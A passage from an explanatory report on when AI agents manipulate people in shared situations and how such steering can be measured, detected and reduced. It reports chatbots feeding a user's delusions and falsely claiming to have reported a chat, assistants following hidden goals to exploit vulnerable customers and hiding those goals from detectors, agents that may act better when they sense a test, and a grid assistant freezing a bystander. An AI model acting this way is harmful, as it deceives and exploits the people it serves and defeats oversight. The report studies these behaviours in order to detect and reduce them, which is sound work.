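After a user sends a delusional message, the chatbot is much more likely to respond in kind, but this effect fades almost at once. The chatbot's effect on the user is weaker but lasts longer, and after about two turns it is the larger of the two. Over whole conversations, the chatbot's influence on itself was the strongest. On average, it roughly tripled the odds that the chatbot's next message would be delusional. The statistical model fitted the logs much better than a version in which chatbots had no influence on users.

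On this evidence, users set off sudden escalations, and the chatbots kept the story going, largely by staying consistent with what they had already written. The flatmates' assistant might keep its reconciliation story going in the same way.

The method can show that one kind of message tends to follow another, but not that one causes the other. If a conversation turns to levitation beams for an hour, both parties' messages may count as delusional because of the topic, even if neither is persuading the other. The model that labelled each message also read the three before it, so a delusional message from the chatbot may also have made the model more likely to label the user's reply as delusional. Mehta and colleagues note that an experiment would give stronger evidence but would be unethical, since it would mean trying to make people delusional.

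The labels also don't show who introduced each plot point. A message that introduces a threat to the internet and one that merely agrees the threat is real both count as delusional. Researchers could list the plot points, as a drama manager's author does, and record who raised each one first. For Brooks, these might include the new framework, the danger to the internet and the report to OpenAI. By his account, ChatGPT supplied the framework, although he had asked the question that led to it. A full list would show who contributed what, but not whether Brooks would have reached the same beliefs with a partner who agreed just as readily but added nothing to the plot.

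## When is steering a shared situation manipulation?

An agent that steers a shared situation is manipulating people when it misleads or pressures them toward an ending, they haven't accepted that kind of steering, and it would have steered them this way whether or not doing so helped them see their own reasons. Philosophers would dispute every part of this definition. Some hold that manipulation must be hidden, others that it must trick or pressure people, and a few doubt that anyone can define it.

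The disagreement affects whether real cases count as manipulation. ChatGPT misled Allan Brooks when it told him that it had reported their conversation to OpenAI. But if manipulation requires an intention to mislead, we could call this manipulation only after showing that the language model had that intention.

### Influence that goes unnoticed

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes their explanation that the target isn't consciously aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it. Persuasion is open, and so is coercion, as when a robber makes sure the victim knows about the gun.

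This account fits Yu and Riedl's drama manager, which shows a player the most tempting wording for one branch and holds back the best wording for the other. The player keeps all her options, so nobody has coerced her, but she can't tell why one of them looks dull. The philosopher Joseph Raz, whom the encyclopedia also quotes, thought that manipulation typically leaves a person's options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions".

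Guilt trips are a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows an example from Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, and her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels terrible and cancels. Janice can see what Mike is doing, yet most people would call it manipulation.

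Defenders of the hidden-influence view can reply that open influence is never manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) classifies influence that people know about as persuasion if they willingly go along with it and as coercion if they don't assent. Neither word fits Janice's case, because Mike gave her hardly any argument and she could still have got on the plane.

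Klenk also objects that the hidden-influence account makes too much depend on the victim. If a car dealer plays on a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it, no manipulation has taken place under this account, even though the dealer did everything a manipulator does. The *Anchorhead* player who felt manipulated raises the same problem. He spotted the blocked action from memory, so under this account the manager would have manipulated him only if his memory had been worse.

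Despite these objections, covertness is still evidence of manipulation, though not a condition for it. People often hide an aim because the person on the receiving end would object to it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman, 2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, but cites guilt trips as a reason not to rely on it completely.

### Influence that leads people astray

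Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares a manipulator to someone operating a machine with three levers: belief, desire and emotion. Each has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and a person should attend to the relevant ones. Her desires should match what she believes she has most reason to do. Her emotions should fit the situation and draw her attention to what matters in it. On this view, someone acts manipulatively when they try to move one of another person's levers away from its ideal setting.

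The theory explains how someone can manipulate with the truth. In one of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack reminds Jill that she might lose her job. The danger is real, but it has nothing to do with the holidays. He brings it up because she is easier to bully when she is anxious. The flatmates' assistant could do much the same by truthfully telling Ben that Ana had cried all night. His guilt might distract him from the thin wall and the night shifts, which the two of them need to sort out.

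Noggle's theory also allows the same technique to be manipulative in one use and not in another, depending on the direction in which the speaker means to move the listener's state of mind. Describing a famine vividly so that someone feels as sad as the facts warrant works on the emotions, but it isn't manipulation.

But Noggle measures that direction by what the speaker considers the ideal setting, just as we judge whether a statement is a lie by whether the speaker believes it. By this definition, sincere people never manipulate. In Barnhill's example, Mike believes Janice ought to feel guilty, so Noggle's definition implies that he isn't manipulating her. The definition is even harder to apply to a language agent. To judge the message about Ana's tears, we would need to know how guilty the assistant thinks Ben should feel, and there may be no fact about that.

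Noggle does not count it as manipulation when someone changes the victim's circumstances without acting on her mind. In a footnote, he suggests calling this "maneuvering" or perhaps "railroading", and compares it to herding cattle and manipulation to riding a horse. A drama manager does both. It changes the player's circumstances when it removes the safe from *Anchorhead*, and it acts on her mind when a vagrant's hint makes her want to visit the crypt.

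The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Shakespeare's *Othello* to show that the line between changing a situation and manipulating a person is blurry in practice. Iago drops a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspect his wife. He moves only a handkerchief, but he does so to change Othello's mind.

### Pressure short of coercion

A third group of philosophers puts manipulation between rational persuasion and force. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who doubts that he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor will be upset if he doesn't. He could refuse, but refusing would be awkward. This account easily covers nagging, sulking and peer pressure, and it fits the companion apps that plead with users who are trying to leave.

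The pressure account doesn't cover influence that puts no pressure on anyone, such as Yu and Riedl's wordings, so most of its supporters claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate. In 1978, Joel Rudinow combined the ideas of deception and pressure by defining manipulation as influence through deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. His definition covers far more cases but doesn't explain what deception and pressure have in common.

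Noggle has since proposed that deception and pressure both work by getting people to make mistakes. A deceived person makes a mistake about the facts, and a person who gives in to pressure acts against her better judgement. Shlomo Cohen instead thinks that manipulation has no strict definition and that cases resemble the clearest examples to varying degrees.

### Influence that ignores people's reasons

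Klenk shifts attention from the method to how the manipulator came to choose it. On his definition, an agent acts manipulatively toward a person if and only if it

1. aims to get that person to do, think or feel something by some method, and
2. disregards whether the method reveals to that person any reasons there may be for doing so.

His example is the notifications that a meditation app sends. To find out whether they are manipulative, we can ask whether the designers would still have sent them if the messages had shown users no reason to meditate. If they would have, because the messages keep people opening the app, the influence is careless and therefore manipulative. (Klenk's text gives "no" as the incriminating answer, but his definition requires "yes".)

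Of the four accounts, this one is the most useful for programs that optimise a score. Yu and Riedl's manager picked wordings that players would like. Whether a wording gave a player a good reason for her choice mattered only if it affected her rating.

Under Klenk's definition, a great deal of influence is manipulation. Most shops don't choose their window displays to reveal customers' reasons for buying, and parents often use whatever works to get toddlers into their coats. Klenk accepts this and denies that manipulation is always wrong. He also counts Mike's guilt trip as manipulation, which is less obvious than he suggests. If Mike thinks his fear is a real reason for Janice to stay at home, and chose his words to make her see it, he hasn't been careless in Klenk's sense.

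Klenk suspects that machines may be unable to avoid manipulation, because most of them can't understand what a reason is. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2021, since a language model can easily write out Ben's reasons for seeing a mediator. The important question now is whether those reasons affect which message the assistant sends.

### Four questions about an AI system

To find something researchers could measure, Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation by AI systems along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

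A system has an incentive to change people if changing them raises its reward in training. Researchers can make this precise with a causal influence diagram, which uses arrows to show how an agent's decisions affect the world and how the world affects its utility, the quantity that training increases. The agent has an incentive to control some variable $X$ if a path of arrows leads from its decision $D$ through $X$ to the utility $U$:

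$$D \to \cdots \to X \to \cdots \to U$$

Suppose developers trained the flatmates' assistant on users' ratings, and people who have just made up give higher ratings. The assistant could then raise its rating by making Ben more willing to apologise, so it would have an incentive to do so. If graders had instead scored each message for accuracy before Ben saw it, changing Ben's willingness to apologise wouldn't have affected the score.

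The diagram doesn't show whether the system acts on its incentive. It can also leave out behaviour learned from the training text. For example, an assistant that learned from novels to push for reconciliation might do so without being rewarded for it.

Intent is meant to distinguish a pattern from an accident. For Carroll and colleagues, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They don't mean that the system is conscious. One proposal they discuss, from Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, is roughly that an agent intended an action $a$ if it performed $a$, had alternatives, and expected none of them to do better:

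$$EU(a) \ge EU(a') \quad \text{for every alternative } a'$$

Here $EU$ is expected utility according to the agent's own expectations and values. Henry Ashton's definition also requires that the system foresaw the result and could observe it. Under that definition, an assistant that couldn't find out whether Ben apologised couldn't have intended the apology. Both definitions are difficult to apply to language models because nobody can directly observe what a model expects or values.

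Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Researchers could ask them, but people may be wrong about how a system works, and the question itself can prompt them to agree that it influenced them. It's also unclear how much people must know for the influence not to be covert, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that one answer fits every context. Ben knows there is an assistant in the chat, but he may not know that it favours an apology, and he almost certainly doesn't know what in its training made it do so. For Ben, knowing the assistant's aim seems to matter most, since he could then discount its advice without understanding its training.

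They cite a definition of harm from Jonathan Richens and colleagues, on which an action harms someone if that person would have been better off overall without it. Applying it requires judging what would have happened without the action. Ben might have moved out, seen a mediator or stayed angry for a year, and he might have apologised anyway. Somebody must also decide which of these would have been better for him, a value judgement that no measurement can replace.

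A classic drama manager rates high on three of the four axes by design. Its evaluation function serves as the utility, and its score depends on what the player does next. Its rule of picking the action with the highest expected score is almost exactly Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test for intent. Its author may also have given it a penalty for being noticed. Intent is much harder to show in a language agent, yet few people would rather have a language agent secretly managing their quarrel than a drama manager managing their game. Much of that preference comes from what players agreed to, which the axes leave out.

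### What European law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans certain manipulative systems in Article 5(1)(a). The ban has four parts:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- Their objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
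- As a result, someone takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, another person or a group.

Franklin and colleagues wrote about the European Parliament's draft of June 2023, which was very similar but required only that harm be "likely". They criticised it for leaving its key terms undefined and for protecting behaviour but not preferences, since a system could change what someone wants now and affect what she does only much later.

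According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even if a company did not intend to manipulate people, despite the word "purposefully" in the ban's wording. This matters for language agents because their makers may never have chosen the endings the agents favour.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 (Inside Privacy, *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*). Two days later, the European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) as a draft whose content it had approved. A later version is dated 29 July 2025. The law firm Arthur Cox, in *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, described the guidelines as non-binding when they came out.

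Hidden guidance in a game would rarely break this law. A secret drama manager may well impair a player's ability to make an informed decision, and she may enter a wood she would otherwise have avoided, but meeting a fictional ogre there isn't significant harm. The game might break the law if it steered her into spending her savings or kept a child playing through the night.

The harm requirement also makes the law a poor fit for slow steering. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, points out that the Act covers harm that builds up over time, but he doubts that it will prevent harm from long chatbot conversations, because each exchange looks insignificant. If a companion app delayed one goodbye by a minute or two, nobody would call that significant harm, but it might become significant if it happened every night for a year. Krook also doubts that telling users they are talking to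 a machine is enough, since there is growing evidence that such labels can increase their trust in it.

### A working definition

None of these accounts was written for a scene that several people share. The definition below is this reference's own. It combines the philosophers' accounts with what players of role-playing games accept and resent. An agent manipulates a participant in a shared situation if all three of these conditions hold:

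1. It steers by misleading the participant, by withholding something that matters to their choice, by secretly cancelling a choice it invited them to make, or by pressure that has little to do with the merits of the options.
2. It would have used this method whether or not the method helped the participant see their own reasons.
3. The participant hasn't accepted this kind of steering, with a fair idea of what it involves and a real chance to leave.

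The second condition, which comes from Klenk, allows the assistant some harmless discretion. It can leave out Ana's angriest message if the message would distract Ben from what he has to decide, because the omission helps him weigh his reasons. But it fails the test if it would have left the message out even when it wouldn't have distracted Ben, because anger spoils a reconciliation. For a program, "would have" refers to behaviour and doesn't require a conscious motive. Harm isn't a condition, but it affects how bad the manipulation is.

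The table applies the definition to six cases. It assumes that the flatmates' assistant picks its messages for their effect on Ben and that the companion app's character has a crisis whenever the user says goodnight.

| Case | Misleads, withholds, cancels or pressures? | Regardless of the person's reasons? | Accepted? | Manipulation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drama manager that players know about | Yes, in some scenes | Yes, it serves the author's score | Yes, if they can leave | No, within what they accepted |
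| Secret drama manager | Yes, if it cancels choices or hides options | Yes | Only as far as players expect any game to guide them | Yes for secret cancellations, doubtful for hints |
| Personalised wordings | Yes, it withholds the most convincing lines | Yes, it works for any target | No | Yes, with little at stake |
| Flatmates' assistant that hides its aim | Yes, it withholds the aim | Yes | No | Yes |
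| Same assistant, stating its aim | Not if it presents the other endings fairly | Possibly | Only if both flatmates agree and can switch it off | No if it is fair, yes if it nags or leaves things out |
| Companion app that prolongs a drama | Yes, it applies pressure | Yes, if it serves time spent in the app | The fiction, but not the delay | Yes |

Opinions of the secret drama manager are mixed because players react differently to its different actions. In the *Anchorhead* study, a beginner didn't seem to mind secret hints, but another player resented a blocked action.

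Stating an aim is a limited safeguard against manipulation by the flatmates' assistant. Mike stated his aim too. If the assistant says it wants Ana and Ben to make up but never mentions a mediator, Ben knows which outcome it prefers but still lacks an option he might have preferred. Consent is also harder to obtain in a shared situation than between two parties. If Ana installs the assistant and tells it to encourage an apology, she has agreed to the steering, but Ben, whom it steers, hasn't.

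Some philosophers would leave consent out of the definition of manipulation. They would call the openly acknowledged drama manager manipulative but see nothing wrong with it. For games, both definitions lead to the same practical conclusions.

### Doesn't all conversation steer?

Anyone who posts in the flatmates' chat makes some endings more likely than others. Even a bare summary of the quarrel has to mention somebody's complaint first. If influence is unavoidable, it may seem unfair to object when an assistant deliberately chooses what influence to have.

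A similar defence has been made of nudges, which are small changes to how people see their options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers it with an example. Jones is on a crowded underground train to a job interview and can't help bumping into other passengers. He deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse the deliberate bump.

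The same goes for wording. Any phrasing of Ben's options will influence him slightly, but if the assistant always picks the phrasing most likely to produce an apology, the small effects add up and push him toward it.

The defence is at least right that a ban on all deliberate influence would be absurd. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a program that chooses the order of maths exercises. It is supposed to change what students believe. People also routinely smooth over awkward moments with flattery and tactful omissions, and Cohen concludes from this that manipulation isn't typically bad. The maths program isn't manipulative under the working definition, because it changes students' beliefs by showing them reasons. Tact is harder to classify, but most people accept it and expect it from their friends.

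### How a language agent differs from a drama manager

Players come to a game to have something happen to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives playing on the emotions in drama and misdirection in games as examples of manipulation that may not be wrong. The arguments over illusionism show that players accept this only within limits, which they can negotiate before they start. People in a group chat have no comparable custom. They may have accepted an assistant that finds recipes and settles whose turn it is to clean, but that doesn't mean they have consented to it arranging situations to influence their emotions.

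The fictional frame also changes what counts as a lie. When the vagrant in *Anchorhead* claims that a key is in the basement, the player knows that there is no vagrant and no key. Brooks had no fictional frame to protect him when ChatGPT told him about a report to OpenAI. Companion apps are in between. A user may know that the character who begs her to stay is invented, but if she stays, she still loses her evening.

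The stakes are usually lower in a game than in real life. A player who dislikes the ending can start again, but Ben can't easily get back a room he turned down because he believed the quarrel was over. There are exceptions, since a game can take up years of someone's life and many group chats are about minor things.

Someone chose a drama manager's goal, whether it serves its author's taste or, in Yu and Riedl's 2015 version, the player's predicted enjoyment. It is harder to say whose preferences a language agent serves. The assistant's tendency to favor apologies may come from its operator's prompt, the people who rated its answers or old novels, but not from Ana or Ben.

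It wouldn't be enough for the assistant to aim at what is good for them. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulating a person for her own good still imposes an end on her, because it doesn't treat her as free to decide whether and how to pursue her goals. A defender could answer that friends do this for each other, for example by using a guilt trip to stop someone from going back to an abusive partner. The encyclopedia suggests that even then, it would have been better to find another way.

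Finally, a drama manager has an author who can answer for it. Anyone who thinks *Anchorhead* gives players too little choice can look up the weight on the choices feature and ask the author why it isn't higher. The flatmates' assistant has no such weight, and its developers could truthfully say they never decided it should prefer apologies.

That reply doesn't clear them. The encyclopedia discusses the possibility of calling a system manipulative when its designer didn't take enough care to prevent manipulation, even if nobody intended any. Carroll and colleagues also insist that designers remain responsible when their systems act in ways they didn't predict. A drama manager's author has to defend the ending she chose, and the assistant's developers have to show that they checked which endings it steers people toward, and how.

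## How can manipulative steering be detected and reduced?

Researchers can detect steering by replaying a scene with and without the agent and comparing the endings. Honest advice changes endings too, so researchers need further tests to tell whether the steering is manipulative. Detectors that use only the text of the conversation catch many manipulative messages but make frequent mistakes. Developers could use several training methods to make agents steer less, although most of the evidence for these methods comes from small simulations.

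### Comparing endings with and without the agent

Suppose testers simulate the flatmates' quarrel many times. Without the assistant, Ben apologises in a third of the runs, the two accept a mediator in a third, and Ben moves out in a third. When the assistant hints at an apology, the shares become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which drama-management researchers used to compare a manager's stories with the author's target, turns this shift into a single number:

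$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = 0.6 \log_2 \frac{0.6}{1/3} + 0.2 \log_2 \frac{0.2}{1/3} + 0.2 \log_2 \frac{0.2}{1/3} \approx 0.21 \text{ bits}$$

The divergence would be 0 if the assistant changed nothing and about 1.58 bits if it made the apology certain. The measure is standard, but applying it to the endings of a shared conversation is this report's proposal. Testers also need enough runs to distinguish the assistant's effect from chance. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, they would need about 50 runs with this hint and 50 without the assistant. A weaker hint that raised the share of apologies from 33% to 43% would require about 400 of each.

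Carroll and colleagues warn against using how people were before they used a system as the baseline, because people change anyway, often for the better. Ben, for example, might have calmed down overnight without any help.

Akbulut and colleagues used another baseline when they generated conversations between a language model and simulated participants. In the control conversations, they prompted the model to help the participant reach a decision instead of pushing one option. This separates the effect of a hidden goal from the effect of talking to a chatbot at all. It would be a poor baseline on its own for the flatmates' assistant, though. If the assistant favours apologies unprompted, it will also favour them in the control runs, so only a comparison with runs without the assistant will reveal that tendency.

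Even a large divergence doesn't show manipulation. The assistant could produce the same 0.21-bit divergence by inventing a story about Ana crying or by truthfully telling Ben that she would welcome an apology.

### Testing whether a choice still matters

A director can cancel Ben's choices without changing how often each ending occurs. To detect this, testers can vary what Ben does and see whether the ending varies with it. A suitable measure is mutual information, which captures how much one thing reveals about another. If $C$ is Ben's choice and $O$ is the outcome, it is

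$$I(C;O) = \sum_{c,o} P(c,o)\,\log_2 \frac{P(o \mid c)}{P(o)}$$

Suppose Ben is equally likely to be conciliatory or firm. If the quarrel ends in an apology 80% of the time when he is conciliatory and 20% of the time when he is firm, the mutual information between his attitude and the outcome is 0.28 bits. If a director arranges an apology half the time whatever Ben does, the mutual information is zero.

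Half of all runs end in an apology in both cases, so the outcomes are equally varied and the divergence between the two distributions is zero. Mutual information, however, shows that Ben has lost his influence. It therefore separates variety from agency, as Nelson and Mateas wanted, and would also detect a quantum ogre, which turns up in whichever wood the players enter.

The measure shows whether a choice mattered, but not whether it had the effect Ben wanted. If apologies followed firmness 80% of the time and conciliation 20% of the time, the result would still be 0.28 bits. The measure also depends on how often he makes each choice. If strong hints make him conciliatory 98% of the time, it falls to about 0.02 bits, even though each choice has the same effect as before. Testers looking for cancelled choices should therefore set Ben's behaviour themselves. Letting him choose freely instead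 tests whether the agent has narrowed what he does.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, use mutual information to measure what an assistant does to a bystander, someone who shares a space with the assistant's user but isn't the person it serves. Ben is a bystander if Ana installed the assistant. They call the information that a person's actions carry about later states of the world "effective empowerment":

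$$E^H(s) = I(A_{0:H-1}; S_H \mid S_0 = s)$$

Here $s$ is the starting state, $A_{0:H-1}$ is the person's next $H$ actions, and $S_H$ is the state after them. The bystander's loss is their average empowerment under a reference assistant minus their average under the trained one. For example, Ben loses 0.28 bits if his average empowerment is 0.28 bits under the reference assistant and zero under the director.

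Yang and colleagues worked with small grids, where a program can list every state. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) estimates a similar quantity from text records of language agents' actions, which suggests that the approach could extend to conversations. But it measures the agents' influence, so testers would have to adapt it to measure Ben's.

### Measures from interactive narrative

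Researchers in interactive narrative have developed simpler measures. *Objective Metrics for Interactive Narrative* (Szilas and Ilea, 2014) calculates indicators such as the diversity of stories and the range, frequency and variety of choices. In a laboratory experiment, two of these indicators correlated with some aspects of the experience that players reported in questionnaires. However, counting choices can't reveal cancellation, because a program can offer many choices and ignore them all.

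*WhatELSE* (2025), which describes a tool for writing interactive stories, comes closer to the mutual-information test. It measures a player's impact by generating the plots that follow two opposite actions and calculating how different they are. Since a language model can produce different plots even after the same action, testers should also compare repeated runs of one action. *WhatELSE* also treats a wider variety of plots as a sign of stronger agency, but it generated those plots without any player actions, and a director that picked endings at random would do well on that measure.

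*Analysing the Narrative Paradox through Formal Models and Properties in Interactive Narrative* (Clerc, Sallak and colleagues, 2026) defines four properties that a program can calculate from the record of a game. The "narrative paradox" is the conflict between the player's freedom and the manager's control.

- Player agency is the share of the player's proposed actions that the manager accepts.
- Controllability is the share of all events and actions in the story that the manager triggered.
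- Author intent is the share of the author's required situations, or islands, that the story passes through.
- Robustness is the share of games that reach an ending instead of getting stuck.

In a test of three managers, a language model played 100 games of *Little Red Riding Hood* with each one. The permissive manager invents new actions to match what the player types. The scripted manager accepts only actions the author planned for. The guarded manager also blocks planned actions that would leave the story stuck.

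| Manager | Player agency | Controllability | Author intent | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Scripted | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Guarded | 0.19 | 0.83 | Maximal by design | Maximal by design |

The table shows the expected trade-off between the permissive and scripted managers, but the guarded manager scores higher on agency than the scripted one even though it has an extra reason to refuse actions. The acceptance rate depends partly on what the player proposes, so it measures even freedom of action only roughly. It also doesn't measure the effect of the player's choices, which mutual information could.

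Calculating these properties also requires an explicit record of the state of the world. The language-model managers that Clerc and colleagues compared in a companion paper keep such a record. A group chat has none, so testers would first have to work out facts from the messages, such as whether Ben has apologised.

### Testing for hidden aims and disregard of reasons

An agent can leave Ben's choice intact and still mislead him about it. Under the working definition, whether an agent is being manipulative also depends on whether it would have used the same method regardless of people's reasons. This report proposes three tests that would help determine that.

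The simplest check is to ask the assistant which ending it favours and compare its answer with the replays. If it says it has no preference but the share of replays ending in an apology rises from a third to 60%, Ben can't rely on its answer. The mismatch doesn't prove that the assistant is lying, because a language model may have tendencies it can't report.

Testers can also tell Ben what the assistant is aiming for and run the scene again. If apologies fall back to a third, the hint worked only because he didn't know the aim. If they stay at 60%, the influence didn't depend on concealment, but it could still be manipulative, just as the guilt trip from Janice's father worked even though she knew what he wanted.

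The third test changes the assistant's preferred ending but keeps the facts the same. An assistant that favours an apology might tell Ben that Ana has calmed down, while one that favours a mediator might tell him that she is still furious. Ana's mood is the same in both runs, so at least one statement is false. Differences in emphasis are harder to judge because both versions could be true, so testers would have to check whether either version leaves out something that matters to Ben's choice.

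In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a related swap to study assistants on company websites. They first asked each model 20 times which of two options it recommended, and kept the scenarios in which it clearly preferred one. They then added a line to the company's hidden prompt telling the assistant to get the customer to take the other option. In one scenario, an airline customer who is short of money can choose a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The assistant recommended the refund all 20 times when it had no goal, but when its goal was the voucher, it recommended the voucher, "considering how tight things are right now".

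Each message from a vulnerable customer had a matching version that differed by one sentence, such as whether money was "extremely tight" or "not an issue". This let Jiang and colleagues calculate how much a goal makes an assistant target vulnerable people:

$$\tau = (e_{\text{goal, vulnerable}} - e_{\text{no goal, vulnerable}}) - (e_{\text{goal, control}} - e_{\text{no goal, control}})$$

Here $e$ is the share of replies that use the customer's situation to push the goal. Across nine open models, $\tau$ was 10.4 percentage points for customers short of money and 6.7 for anxious ones. Of the 15 models tested, 12 targeted at least one of these groups. GPT-5.4-mini did the opposite for customers short of money ($\tau$ was −6.7 points), and advised one of them against a paid seat selection despite instructions to sell it. GPT-6.1-sol hardly ever followed the hidden goal.

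Matched messages could also test whether an assistant disregards reasons. Testers could change the flatmates' story so that the noise came from a neighbour and see whether the assistant still pushed Ben to apologise. But the voucher method can't be applied unchanged to an assistant that prefers an ending without being told to. The method treats what the model recommends when it has no assigned goal as neutral, and that recommendation may already reflect a familiar storyline.

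### Detectors that read the conversation

A consumer-protection agency that receives a complaint usually can't replay the conversation, and may have only the messages without the hidden prompt. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained detectors that need only the text, using replies labelled by two language models. Where two human annotators agreed with each other, the models' labels matched theirs 96% of the time.

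The hardest task was distinguishing replies that exploited a customer's situation from others that pushed the same kind of goal. Half of the test replies were exploitative, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Detector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Word counts in the reply | 64% |
| Best language models without special training | 62% |
| Trained detector, reply only | 79% |
| Trained detector, customer's message and reply | 83% |

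The best detector also worked on models absent from its training data. It missed more exploitative replies to vulnerable customers (14% to 30%, depending on the model and the vulnerability) than to matching control customers (3% to 16%). Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is because comforting and manipulative sentences share many words when the customer is in distress.

False alarms would be a bigger problem if exploitation were less common than in the test. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 sales pitches are exploitative and a detector classifies 83% of each kind correctly. It would catch 83 exploitative pitches and wrongly flag 153 of the other 900. Such a detector could help choose conversations for a person to review, but it is too unreliable for automatic punishment.

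Detectors can often identify whether a company set an assistant's goal, but they are much less reliable when the company's prompt tells the assistant to hide it. Jiang and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. On open models, AUROC was about 95% when the prompt stated the goal without asking for concealment. When the prompt told the assistant to hide the goal and write like a neutral adviser, AUROC fell to 61% for open models and 53% for closed ones, close to guessing. Training on a mixture of prompt styles raised the figure for closed models to 84%. Exploitation stayed detectable at around 90%, so a detector may flag that an assistant is using someone's worries without identifying who wanted it to.

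A manipulative message may also fail to change what people believe. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people talk to GPT-4o about everyday problems and rate a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after. In some conversations the model had a hidden incentive, such as making the user more dependent on it. Scores from four earlier methods for judging manipulation or persuasion had almost no correlation with how far people's beliefs moved, except for a general rating of persuasiveness, which had a correlation of only 0.14.

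The detectors are still useful, because a lie can be wrong even if nobody believes it, and the working definition doesn't require harm. But an agency that wants to know how much an assistant changes people's minds has to measure the change as well as read the messages.

### What these tests can miss

Replays need someone to play Ana and Ben, and language models aren't very good at predicting how people respond. Shen and colleagues gave four models a finished conversation and the person's initial rating, and asked them to predict the final one. The correlation between predicted and real changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. GPT-4o did best, with a typical error of 20 points. But the real changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so predicting the average change for everyone would have been nearly as accurate.

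A replay is probably harder, because the simulator also has to write the person's replies. The experiment used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Information about participants' personalities and backgrounds made little difference.

Errors can also reinforce each other when one model fills several roles in a test. *CogManip* (2026) tests 13 models for manipulation in longer conversations and uses GPT-4o as both the simulated user and the judge. If GPT-4o doesn't detect a certain kind of pressure, the simulated user may not react to it and the judge may not report it. Testers should at least check some of the replays against conversations with human volunteers.

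An agent might also recognise that it is being tested. A quarrel with two neat positions and three possible endings looks artificial, and an agent that has learned to behave well in tests may hint less than it would in a real chat. Testers could start from real conversations, with the participants' permission, but they couldn't be sure of removing every clue that the agent is being tested.

Slow steering is easy to miss because each message has little effect. Suppose each message from the assistant multiplies the apology's coefficient by 1.5, as in the earlier example. One message shifts the endings by 0.03 bits, but four together shift them by 0.44, about 16 times as much. The detectors that Jiang and colleagues trained read one reply at a time, so they aren't designed to catch slow steering. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system trained to increase its reward over many steps has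 more opportunities to manipulate. A recommender may be able to make someone addicted over several months, though not with one video. Tests for slow steering therefore have to compare whole conversations, which takes more resources and leaves more room for a simulator's errors to accumulate.

### Rewarding people's influence

Nelson and Mateas made their drama manager intervene less by giving the player's choices more weight. Developers could similarly reward a language agent for preserving people's influence. Mutual information between people's choices and the outcome would be a better measure of that influence than the number of available options, because even a very strong hint doesn't change that number.

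It would still matter whose influence the agent preserved. Yang and colleagues tested this on small grids with walls and boxes, where a user and a bystander each try to reach their own goals and an assistant can move boxes to help the user. One version of the assistant learned to increase the user's empowerment, while another inferred the user's goal and helped with that. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander ended up with less influence than under an assistant that acted at random.

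| What the assistant can do | Increases the user's empowerment | Helps with the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Neither assistant had a reason to harm the bystander. In one layout, the bystander started trapped behind a box, and the assistant learned to leave the box there because moving it never helped the user. When the assistant could freeze the bystander, the version that pursued the user's goal often did. Yang and colleagues suspect it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The other version already expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less to gain from freezing them.

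These results suggest that the goals the assistant learns matter as much as its abilities. They also show that Ana's consent isn't enough, because an assistant that helps her get her apology could treat Ben's preference for a mediator as an obstacle.

Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant to increase the user's and bystander's empowerment together. They looked at 106 layouts in which an assistant trained only for the user had reduced the bystander's influence. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but it significantly reduced the user's reward. Someone still has to decide how much Ana's influence should count relative to Ben's, because this can't be derived mathematically. The assistant would also need to know what each person could do, which is much harder in a group chat than on a grid.

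### Stopping where a person has to decide

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, took a simpler approach for programming assistants. Their method, Empower, trains an assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. For each training example, they take a program that a person wrote, cut it at a random point and select the longest continuation that a language model finds sufficiently predictable:

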